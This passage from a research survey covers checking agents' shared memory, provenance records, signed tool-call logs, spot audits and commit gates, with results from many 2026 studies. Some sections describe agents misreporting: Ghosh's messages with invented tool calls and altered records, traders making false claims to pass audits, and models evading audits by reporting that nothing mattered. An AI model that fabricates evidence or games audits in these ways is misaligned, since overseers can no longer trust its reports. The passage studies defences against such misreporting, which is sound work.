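Zhou tested the gate only on charts, with one agent and the 4-billion-parameter model, and warns against applying the results to leading models. On the open-ended questions, the board mainly shortened the answers, from 27 tokens to 20 on average. A gate might not help there, because checking for support doesn't make an answer more complete. The drop in score on those questions may also be due to chance, according to Zhou's resampling analysis.

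Two measures from *ConsistencyGate* (2026) are useful for judging a gate. The contamination rate is the share of stored facts that are wrong, and admission recall is the share of correct facts that the gate lets in. In a sample of 100 notes that Zhou checked by hand, 8% of the notes the gate approved were unsupported, and it approved 64% of the supported ones. Like appointed verifiers, the gate accepted some unsupported notes, but it more often rejected supported ones. These rejections did little harm in CoSee because the model could still see the chart when it answered. In the trial example, if only the reading agent can open the paper, rejecting a correct patient count leaves its teammates without one.

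The gate might also have passed the note about the death penalty. If the chart did show 27%, the note was supported, and the mistake was treating the percentage as a number of people.

### Gates for a team's memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested gates with several agents and a stronger model. Teams of six agents read invented sources, some of them false, and proposed claims for a shared memory. A separate agent then answered questions using only that memory. With Claude Opus 5 in every role, the gates admitted these shares of the claims:

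| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A source supports it and none contradicts it | 67% | 53% |
| A model judges that it belongs in the memory | 47% | 44% |
| Two independent sources support it | 25% | 11% |
| A current source marked as authoritative supports it and none contradicts it | 12% | 35% |

The model's judgement was nearly useless as a filter, since it admitted false and true claims at almost the same rate. It had a harder task than Zhou's checker, which could compare each note with the chart. Here the source could be false, so a false claim could still match it.

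The rule based on authoritative sources did best, but it depends on accurate labels. When the researchers reworded false claims or marked their sources as authoritative, no gate that a real team could use rejected them reliably. The rule was also too strict for tasks that required combining a background fact with later information, and the final agent never answered those correctly.

Admitting a false entry to shared memory matters because the agents that read it rarely correct it. In Li and colleagues' test of four models, the final agent repeated a false belief in 97 to 99% of cases when nothing in the memory contradicted it. The memory product mem0 merged many duplicate claims in the same test, but false beliefs were about as common in answers based on it as in answers based on an ordinary store.

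### What the fields should say

Structured fields can help even without a gate, because they tell a reader what to open. The first two entries in the trial example might look like this:

| Field | Patient count | Complication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1,240 patients enrolled | 5.0% had the complication |
| Source | Trial paper, page 3, flow chart | 62 / 1,240 |
| Built from | Trial paper, first published version | Patient count, version 1; complication count, version 1 |
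| Author | Reading agent | Calculating agent |
| Verification status | Unchecked; chart blurred | Summarising agent repeated the division; inputs unchecked |
| Version | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an agent now opens the paper and finds 1,024. It adds version 2 of the patient count, with the status "matches the text of the paper, checked by the calculating agent". The complication rate still lists version 1 among its inputs, so a simple program with no information about the trial can flag the rate as out of date. This works only if the fields stay attached to the entry, and summaries often drop them.

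Few systems record enough to do this. *MemShift* (2026) identifies only one memory format, MIF, that can store the version of a source document. The field is optional, and MIF has no rule for what should happen to other entries when the version changes.

Agents may also fill in the fields badly. CoSee's entries had a field for a pointer to the relevant part of the image, but fewer than 5% of the chart notes contained a valid one. When Zhou required pointers, the models often marked the whole image or an irrelevant part of it.

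Software can fill in some fields more reliably than an agent can. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent submits six fields, and the system adds others that the agent cannot set, including the time, the source, an authority score and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it. A harness can record which agent wrote a note and which files it had opened, but it can't check whether the agent read the right number from a chart.

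A status field can control what other agents do with an entry. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory in which a new entry starts as raw or tentative and may later become validated, committed and finally "action-safe". Other agents don't normally see tentative entries. The system also blocks irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while any tentative entry is waiting for a decision.

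Before committing an entry, MemTX checks four things:

1. The writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source is highly trusted.
2. The entry has not expired.
3. It doesn't lose out to a conflicting entry.
4. Nobody is withdrawing an entry that it depends on.

None of these checks involves opening the source. If the reading agent was confident about its 1,240 and no other entry contradicted it, the number could pass all four. "Committed" therefore does not mean that anyone has compared the entry with the paper.

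### Two records in use

Margalit and colleagues tested whether their own memory service, MemClaw, keeps track of its entries, but didn't compare it with any other service. In one experiment, they wrote 50 chains of four entries, each linked to the entry before it. The service returned every chain complete and with the right authors, taking about 0.3 seconds per step. The test program had supplied the links, so the experiment shows that the service preserves provenance but not that agents would record it.

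In another experiment, they wrote pairs of contradictory entries. The service accepted both entries in 90 cases and correctly marked the older one as outdated each time. But a filter for near-duplicates had already rejected 206 of the 400 writes. The repetitive wording of the test entries probably caused some of these rejections, but contradictory facts are often worded similarly anyway. "The trial enrolled 1,240 patients" and "The trial enrolled 1,024 patients" differ by one number, so such a filter could reject the correction as a duplicate.

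Preferring the newer entry can also keep the wrong one. If one agent recorded 1,024 and another later misread the chart as 1,240, this rule would retire the correct number. The tests measured whether the service handled entries as intended, not whether the entries were true.

The tests also revealed that an agent could fetch an entry from a group it had no permission to read if it knew the entry's identifier. The company fixed this security flaw the next day, and all 36 attempts to exploit it in a follow-up test failed.

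The shared wiki described by Saboia Moreira and Sweet relies more on conventions. Pages have labelled links such as "supports", "criticizes" and "source", and each log entry names a person and the agent they used. Before saving a page, the agent must go through a checklist, which requires, for example, that numbers come from the output of a real script and that negative results be reported truthfully. Agents add corrections without deleting old claims.

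These saved records let the researcher who audited the web-scraping project correct its inflated scores without rerunning the experiments. The faulty metric had also made the program stop exploring pages too early. After the repair, the program extracted 54 concepts from one website instead of 16.

The inflated scores would have met the rule about script output, because a script did produce them, yet Saboia Moreira and Sweet present that rule as protection against this kind of error. Their only evidence is case studies, which don't show whether the wiki works better than ordinary notes.

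### Evidence that a tool call happened

An entry such as "the tests passed" can carry evidence that its author cannot forge. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes a system of "proof-carrying messages" between agents, which works as follows:

1. An agent asks to run a test suite. The request goes through a signer, a separate service that the agent cannot control.
2. A separate program runs the tests and reports the result to the signer, which records it in a log that the agent cannot edit. If the agent runs the tests itself, the log marks the result as the agent's own report.
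3. The agent writes a message claiming that the tests passed and attaches the relevant log records.
4. The signer signs the message, so that any later change is detectable.
5. The receiver checks the signature and the records, then marks each claim proven, unproven or failed.

A claim is proven only if a record from someone other than the agent supports it. It is unproven if the evidence is missing or comes only from the agent, and failed if the evidence is invalid or doesn't show what the agent claims.

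The receiver can check a record without the whole log. The signer combines the records' hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash represents the entire log. To show that one record belongs to a log of a million, the agent has to attach only about 20 hashes.

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies, such as invented tool calls, altered records and claims based on failed tests. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies and accepted 76 only as unproven. It fully accepted 10, all based on evidence that had become outdated. In five of these, the tests had passed but failed after the code changed. In the other five, a later version had replaced the file that the agent claimed to have written.

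Of the 78 honest claims with independent evidence, the receiver marked 76 as proven. In the other two, the agent had reached a website as it claimed, but the site returned a page-not-found error, so the log recorded a failed call. A message with one claim was about 4 to 6 kilobytes, and checking it took about a millisecond. Ghosh designed both the system and the lies, so the acceptance rate may be higher for kinds of lies the test didn't include.

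A proven claim shows only that a particular call returned a particular result, not that the result is right or that the call was a good test. A command can tell a test program to run no tests and still finish successfully, so Ghosh requires receivers to compare the command with the test suites they accept. Receivers must also trust the signer, because anyone who controls the signer can forge the evidence.

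In the trial example, this system could prove that the reading agent had contacted the journal's website, but not that 1,240 is the number in the paper. Confirming the number would require someone to read the chart, since a genuine log could still contain a misreading of it.

The system covers messages, but a harness could attach the same kind of log record to a board entry. Readers would then also need to check the entry's age, since it may stay on the board long after the result has changed.

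### Entries that a program can check

Some entries need less trust because any reader can check them with a program. Ghosh took the idea for the messages from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe. The receiver runs a small proof checker and doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program. The log records in Ghosh's messages are weaker evidence than a proof, because they are only as trustworthy as the signer.

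Program checks are repeatable, but they cover only what someone has specified. According to *VReAct* (2026), a gate based on a compiler or test runner will pass any error that its rule doesn't express. The remaining errors depend on the kind of entry:

| Entry | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Repeat it | The inputs or the choice of formula |
| Program code | Run its tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
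| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | The theorem may not be the one the team needs |
| Record of a tool call | Check the signature and log | The result may be wrong or outdated |
| Figure from a document | Compare it with the document | The document may be wrong |

*MemTX* reports that a program examined 5.5 million possible states of a simplified version of its system and found no violations of the safety rules. The process had also uncovered a real bug, in which the system failed to repair some entries after an agent cancelled a change. But one of the rules requires only that the memory contain at least one action-safe entry before a high-risk action, not that the action depend on that entry. An agent could still act on a different, wrong entry without breaking the rule.

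### Withdrawing an entry and everything built on it

Since no check catches every error, a team also needs a way to withdraw entries that others have already used. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that records the reasons for each belief. Doyle later explained that a record of which information was computed from which lets such a system trace the consequences of a change.

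When a team withdraws an entry, a program can look up every entry that lists it as an input. If one of those entries has another complete set of reasons, it stays. If not, the program marks it as unsupported and repeats the process for the entries built on it. In the trial example, withdrawing the count of 1,240 has these effects:

| Entry | Built from | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 62 complications | The paper | Stays |
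| Complication rate of 5.0% | Patient count and complication count | Loses its support |
| Digest giving the rate | Complication rate | Loses its support |
| Report giving the rate | Digest | Loses its support |
| "More than 1,000 patients enrolled" | Patient count or, separately, the trial's registration | Stays, because the registration gives 1,024 |

The last row shows why deleting everything that used the wrong number would remove too much. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) examined this problem in a network of facts that agents had extracted from scientific papers. After some of the papers were retracted, 32.2% of queries returned contaminated material. Deleting only the facts taken directly from those papers reduced this to 28.0%, because most of the contaminated material was in conclusions and summaries derived from them. Deleting everything downstream would have removed conclusions that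 other papers still supported.

Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory has a similar drawback. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a system that does this after a fault, which is useful when an update fails halfway. But if the team discovers the wrong patient count a week later, restoring a copy from before the error would also remove a week of unrelated work.

Unsupported entries then need different kinds of repair. A program can recalculate the complication rate from the corrected count, but an agent has to rewrite the digest and could introduce a new error. In *MemTX*, withdrawing an entry also withdraws the conclusions based on it and makes affected summaries unavailable until someone rebuilds them. The system flags any actions that relied on the entry, but it cannot recover the money if an agent has already paid a refund.

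Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five models on 90 tasks, 60 of which contained traps such as false tool results and outdated entries. MemTX scored higher than eight alternatives with four of the models and tied with the best alternative with the fifth, which was the strongest model. It was the only method under which no model took a harmful action. The researchers wrote the tasks around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so the results don't show how much it would help an ordinary team.

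A system should usually keep withdrawn entries. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agents' notes, points out that an old record may still be the right answer to a question about the past. If someone asks why last week's report gave a rate of 5.0%, the team needs the old patient count to explain it.

The method finds only the dependencies that someone has recorded. If the summarising agent remembers 1,240 from an earlier conversation and doesn't list the patient count as an input, its digest will stay in place when the count is withdrawn. A harness could instead record every entry that an agent reads, but *MemShift* notes that this only approximates what the agent used. An agent might read 30 entries and rely on two of them, so the harness would flag its work needlessly whenever any of the other 28 changed.

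Other systems try to infer the missing links. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) recovers dependencies that the writer never declared. *TRACE* (2026) first searches broadly for later observations that might invalidate an older entry, then checks each possible conflict against the original evidence. For instance, if a traveller changes destination, TRACE can withdraw a recommendation for the old one, but it doesn't cancel the itinerary because of a later conversation about trains. Inferring links this way again requires a reliable verifier.

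## Which results should be checked when not all can be?

A team may not have the resources to check every entry. Checks are most useful on entries that are likely to be wrong, that affect much later work, and whose errors the check can detect. In some tests, a few well-chosen checks did better than checking everything. But a check that relies on the same faulty source as the entry may be of very little use.

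### What a check is worth to the team

Individual readers tend to check too little because each counts only its own losses. For the whole team, the value of checking an entry is

value = chance of an error × number of results that depend on the entry × chance that the check catches the error

This gives the average number of spoiled results that the check prevents. Suppose a team has 7 units of budget and three unchecked entries:

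| Entry | Chance of an error | Dependent results | Expected loss | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30 | 0.6 | 4 |
| B | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 5 |

If nobody checks anything, the team loses 2.0 results on average. If checks always succeed, the best choice is to check B and C, which uses the whole budget and prevents 1.4 of those losses. Checking A and B would prevent only 1.0, and checking A and C would exceed the budget.

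If C's check goes back to the same faulty source and catches only 30% of errors, its value drops from 1.0 to 0.3. Checking B and C then averts 0.7. Checking A and B becomes the better choice because it averts 1.0 and takes one unit less.

A check can also take more work than it saves. If redoing a spoiled result takes 10 units of work, the reliable check of C saves 10 units on average and takes 5. The weak check saves only 3, less than it takes, so the team should skip it even with budget left over.

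Counting the steps that depend on a result can overstate the damage an error in it would do. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults in the steps of more than 100 LLM workflows. Faults in the last step harmed the final answer most, followed by faults in the first. Faults in between did less harm because later steps often corrected them. Steps that combined many inputs were especially vulnerable, but the number of steps that directly used a result made almost no difference.

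Counting the results that depend on a given result can still help decide whether to check it, because an early result with one direct reader can affect everything after it. But the count should include only the results that an error would spoil. Ro and colleagues placed verifiers on the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs. When a small Llama model carried out the steps, this placement gave more accurate answers than random or evenly spaced verifiers on the same budget.

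Another approach is to give each additional dependent less weight than the one before. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses severity, cost and the logarithm of the number of dependents to decide which faults to repair first in simulated websites. On this scale, 30 dependents count about 1.4 times as much as 10, rather than three times.

### Checking a few steps instead of all

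*SWE-VERIFIER*, which found little benefit from checking every step of a coding agent's work, also tested a selective method. A small model scores each action that the agent proposes. If the score is high, the agent goes ahead. If it is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model chooses among them. These are the results for the model MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 programming tasks:

| What the verifier compares | Tasks solved | Cost |
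|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Alternatives at 3.4% of steps, chosen by a trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09× |
| Alternatives at every step, judged by an untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26× |
| Alternatives at every step, judged by MiniMax itself | 75.3% | 3.35× |
| Three complete attempts, judged by MiniMax itself | 75.9% | 3.50× |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the selective method raised the success rate from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. Both gains are about 1.7 points, while results varied by about 0.5 to 1.4 points between runs. The cost figures exclude the small model.

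Which steps are checked seems to matter more than how many. *SWE-VERIFIER* reports, from one run per setting, that the agent solved 76.6% of tasks when it compared alternatives only while finishing up, which was about 4% of steps. When it compared them at every fifth step, it solved 75.0%, slightly less than with no comparisons.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) directed verifier calls to uncertain intermediate steps in mathematics problems. This gave more accurate answers than three standard methods, including majority voting, with 44% fewer calls. Both studies ran real models, but their verifiers judged possible next steps rather than comparing recorded entries with sources.

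### Close votes and unanimous votes

Krishnamaneni and Kurni examined whether close votes are the ones to check when several agents vote on an answer. They used their model of nine voters, who sometimes all receive the same flawed evidence, and calculated every possible outcome rather than running agents. In the model, a check replaces the majority's answer with a verifier's, which is wrong 2% of the time.

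The value of checking a vote depends on how badly the flawed evidence misleads the voters. Their formula gives these chances that the majority is wrong:

| Vote | Flawed evidence makes each voter 80% likely to be wrong | Flawed evidence makes each voter 90% likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

In the 80% case, checking the 5–4 and 6–3 votes reduces the overall error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%, while the same number of random checks reduces it only to 9.1%. In the 90% case, checking these close votes leaves 10.0% of answers wrong, which is worse than the 9.4% left by random checks, because most of the close votes are 6–3 and those are usually right in this case. Starting with the unanimous votes, where a check helps most, reduces the error rate to 6.7%.

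A team therefore needs to know how often its agents share flawed evidence before it can use close votes to choose which results to check. It can estimate this by checking a random sample of votes at each margin. The verifier also needs better evidence than the voters had. If the verifier is always wrong when the voters receive flawed evidence, checking every vote in the 80% case leaves 11.8% of answers wrong, slightly more than checking none.

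### When the checking tool may be broken

A test program or database can become unreliable without giving an error message. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a team that can use either a check that takes few resources but sometimes degrades, or one that takes more resources but stays reliable. The team can't see whether the first check still works, but it receives imperfect warning signals.

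Suppose an unchecked entry would cost the team 10 units on average. A cheap test costs 1 unit and catches 80% of errors when it works, but only 16% when it is broken. A careful review costs 4 units and always catches 90%. After subtracting the cost of the check, the team saves

- 7.0 units with a working test
- 0.6 units with a broken test
- 5.0 units with a review

Using the test saves 7 − 6.4b units on average, where b is the chance that the test is broken. The team should switch to the review once b is above 31%. If the entry's expected loss were only 4 units, the review would be a net loss, so the team should keep using the test until b reaches 86% and make no check after that.

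Anand and Singh prove that the best policy has this general form under certain assumptions, including that the team makes new errors at the same rate whether or not the tool works. When they dropped that assumption, the best policy did not have this form in 9 of 500 randomly generated cases.

In six simulated scenarios, the adaptive policy reduced the error rate by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with the best fixed mix of checks at the same cost. It made no difference when the warning signals carried no information or when the same check was best whether or not the tool was broken. None of these results comes from running agent teams. The model also assumes that a check doesn't affect later errors, but much of the value of checking a shared entry comes from preventing errors in later work.

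### A second model or a second source

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, ran small language models with 4 to 10 billion parameters. The agents proposed actions that change a system, such as restarting a job, and a commit gate decided whether to allow each one. In many of the 2,880 scenarios, the data had become outdated, sometimes in several places at once.

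The researchers compared four ways of making two checks, where both had to approve the action:

| Second check | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model. But when every source was out of date, even two different models with separate sources approved 41.4% of the unsafe actions.

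Zheng and colleagues then assigned 1 unit to another look at data from the same source, 3 to an independent source, 2 to an exact rule in the target system, and 10 to a human decision. A program chose among these checks using visible signs such as the age of the data. For the same number of units as having two models vote on the same source, this reduced unsafe actions from 27.8% to 12.7% of all proposals and increased the share of tasks completed safely without human help from 40.6% to 51.7%.

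The selection worked less well with unfamiliar faults. A version tuned to allow at most 5% unsafe actions allowed 16% and 26% on two kinds of fault missing from its training data. An independent source is also useful only if the verifier can interpret it, and its benefit disappeared on questions about financial reports. One verifier approved slightly more wrong answers with the correct independent table than with the corrupted one, and the other rejected everything.

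### Random spot checks

Random checks can estimate how often entries are wrong, which a team needs to know to judge how useful any other check is. If reliable checks of 60 randomly chosen entries find no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%, because at a 5% rate the chance of finding none would be only 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Checks aimed at suspicious entries can't estimate the error rate in the rest of the record.

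Random checks might also discourage false reports. In an experiment in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), a GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades to another that managed risk. Each proposal included typed claims, which are statements in fixed fields, such as whether the risk was within the limit. When each proposal had a 30% chance of being audited, 0.2% of approved trades broke the rules. The rate was still only 0.4% when the researchers doubled the trader's reward for an approval and halved its penalty for a failed audit.

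Bańka and Chudziak attribute this discipline to the threat of audits, but their results don't establish that. Fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules even with no audits at all. Their own formula also suggests that the audits were too rare to deter a trader that cared only about its payoff. If a successful false claim earns V and detection costs L, a false claim pays on average

(1 − p) × V − p × L

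where p is the chance of detection. Honesty pays better only if p is greater than V / (V + L). With the original reward of 1 and penalty of 2, that means more than 33%. With the changed values, it means more than 67%. A 30% audit rate can't reach either level, so something else probably kept the trader honest, such as its earlier training.

The typed claims themselves had a clearer effect. When a trade was close to the limits but allowed, the risk manager approved it more than 96% of the time with the claims and at most about 9% of the time without them.

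Deterrence works only if an agent expects a penalty and changes its behaviour to avoid it. Each trade in the experiment was a separate game, so the trader had no chance to learn from being caught. Many deployed agents are in a similar position, because the model's weights don't change while it works and a new session may have no record of earlier audits. A prompt can announce a penalty, but the model may not change its behaviour in response. Penalties also don't prevent honest mistakes, such as misreading 1,024 as 1,240. Audits can still find these mistakes, and developers can use the results in later training.

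Even with a strategic agent, a larger penalty may not produce more honest reports. Suppose an audit uses resources worth c to the auditor, who gains B from catching a false report. Checking benefits the auditor only if more than c / B of the reports are false, so the equilibrium share of false reports is c / B, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only lets the auditor check less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties", though it notes that people in laboratory experiments respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. A harness that audits at a fixed rate avoids the problem because it doesn't audit less when the penalty rises.

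Audits also shouldn't depend entirely on what an agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to say which parts of a question had influenced their answers. If audits focus on the parts reported as important, a model can avoid them by reporting that nothing mattered. When five commercial models were told the payoffs explicitly, the audit rule almost always determined whether they reported honestly or evaded audits in this way. Giving every part some fixed chance of an audit removes the advantage of reporting nothing. Similarly, if a team checks only entries marked "uncertain", an agent can avoid being checked by leaving out the mark.

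### At writing, at first use or before acting

The best time for a check depends on how many entries the team will use and how quickly they go out of date:

| Time of check | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent writes the entry | Protects every reader, and the source is still at hand | Spends effort on entries that nobody may use |
| When an agent first uses the entry | Covers only entries that someone needs | The reader may have to find and open the source |
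| Before an irreversible action | Uses the latest information | Other work may already depend on a wrong entry |

Suppose agents eventually use 60% of entries, and checking an entry at first use takes 1,000 tokens. Waiting until first use then takes an average of 600 tokens per entry written, so checking all entries when they are written saves tokens only if each check takes fewer than 600. Waiting also requires the first reader to record the result, or later readers may repeat the check.

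Checking results as they are written to shared state may filter out very little. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a Qwen model checked proposed memories against the passages they cited. It admitted 90.4% of the supported memories but also 84.6% of the unsupported ones. Showing it more of the history and asking for a more detailed check reduced the admission rate for unsupported memories only to 76.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

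Waiting for a check also delays other agents. Ro and colleagues let later steps start while a check was running, and discarded the results of those steps if the check failed. This reduced the average time to a verified answer by 22 to 49%, depending on the benchmark. A team can't use this method for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment.

Whether to check before such an action also depends on how much a mistake would cost. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored 60 days ago. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a perfect check costs 2 units, and refusing to ship costs 20. Checking first then costs 4 units on average, because the agent always spends 2 on the check and has a 10% chance of finding a wrong address and refusing to ship. If the package contains documents and losing it would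 cost 10 units, shipping without a check costs 1 unit on average, so the agent should ship. If the package is worth 1,000 units, shipping without a check costs 100 on average, so the agent should check first.

An imperfect check can be useless when the stakes are very high. If it gives the right answer only 90% of the time, even a confirmed address has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. For a package worth 5,000 units, the expected loss from shipping is then 61 units, more than the cost of refusing. No result would make shipping worthwhile, so the agent should refuse without checking.

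Wang and colleagues tested a program that follows this reasoning with agents in a simulated environment. The program spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved any harmful actions. In a second environment it spent 21.3% less, with slightly lower task success. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for strictness at this stage because an agent can recover from refusing a valid action, but some wrong actions can't be reversed.

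A correct check can be out of date moments later. In a test with a real database, Zheng and colleagues had another program change the data after the last check but before the action. Every gate that relied only on language-model verifiers allowed the same 12 unsafe actions in 36 trials. When the database tested all the conditions as part of the action, it allowed no unsafe actions in 216 trials, which included those 36. The researchers forced the timing, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. This protection works only for conditions that a database can test, such as whether an approval is still valid.

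### More agents or more checks?

Adding agents is another way to spend tokens on accuracy. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout:

| System | Correct answers | Tokens compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00× |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27× |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34× |
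| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39× |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36× |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33× |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49× |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it works, was more accurate than the single agent overall. The ranking also depended on the tasks. In a single run on GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and file reading, Jarvis solved 46.7% of tasks with 28% fewer tokens than the single agent, which solved 37.6%.

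EvoAgent gained 3 percentage points for 27% more tokens, while *SWE-VERIFIER* gained 1.7 points for 9% more cost. These results suggest that selective checks gain more per unit of cost, but the comparison isn't fair because the two studies used different models and tasks. Ro and colleagues found that a single verifier could cost up to 53 times as much as the work it checked, and that some verifiers lowered accuracy.

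Adding agents can make a team lose a correct answer it already had. Fu and colleagues examined 371 mathematics problems from one ChatEval run and compared the first agent's answer with the team's final one. The team changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones. A simple program that compared the two answers could have flagged all 42 changes for a closer check.
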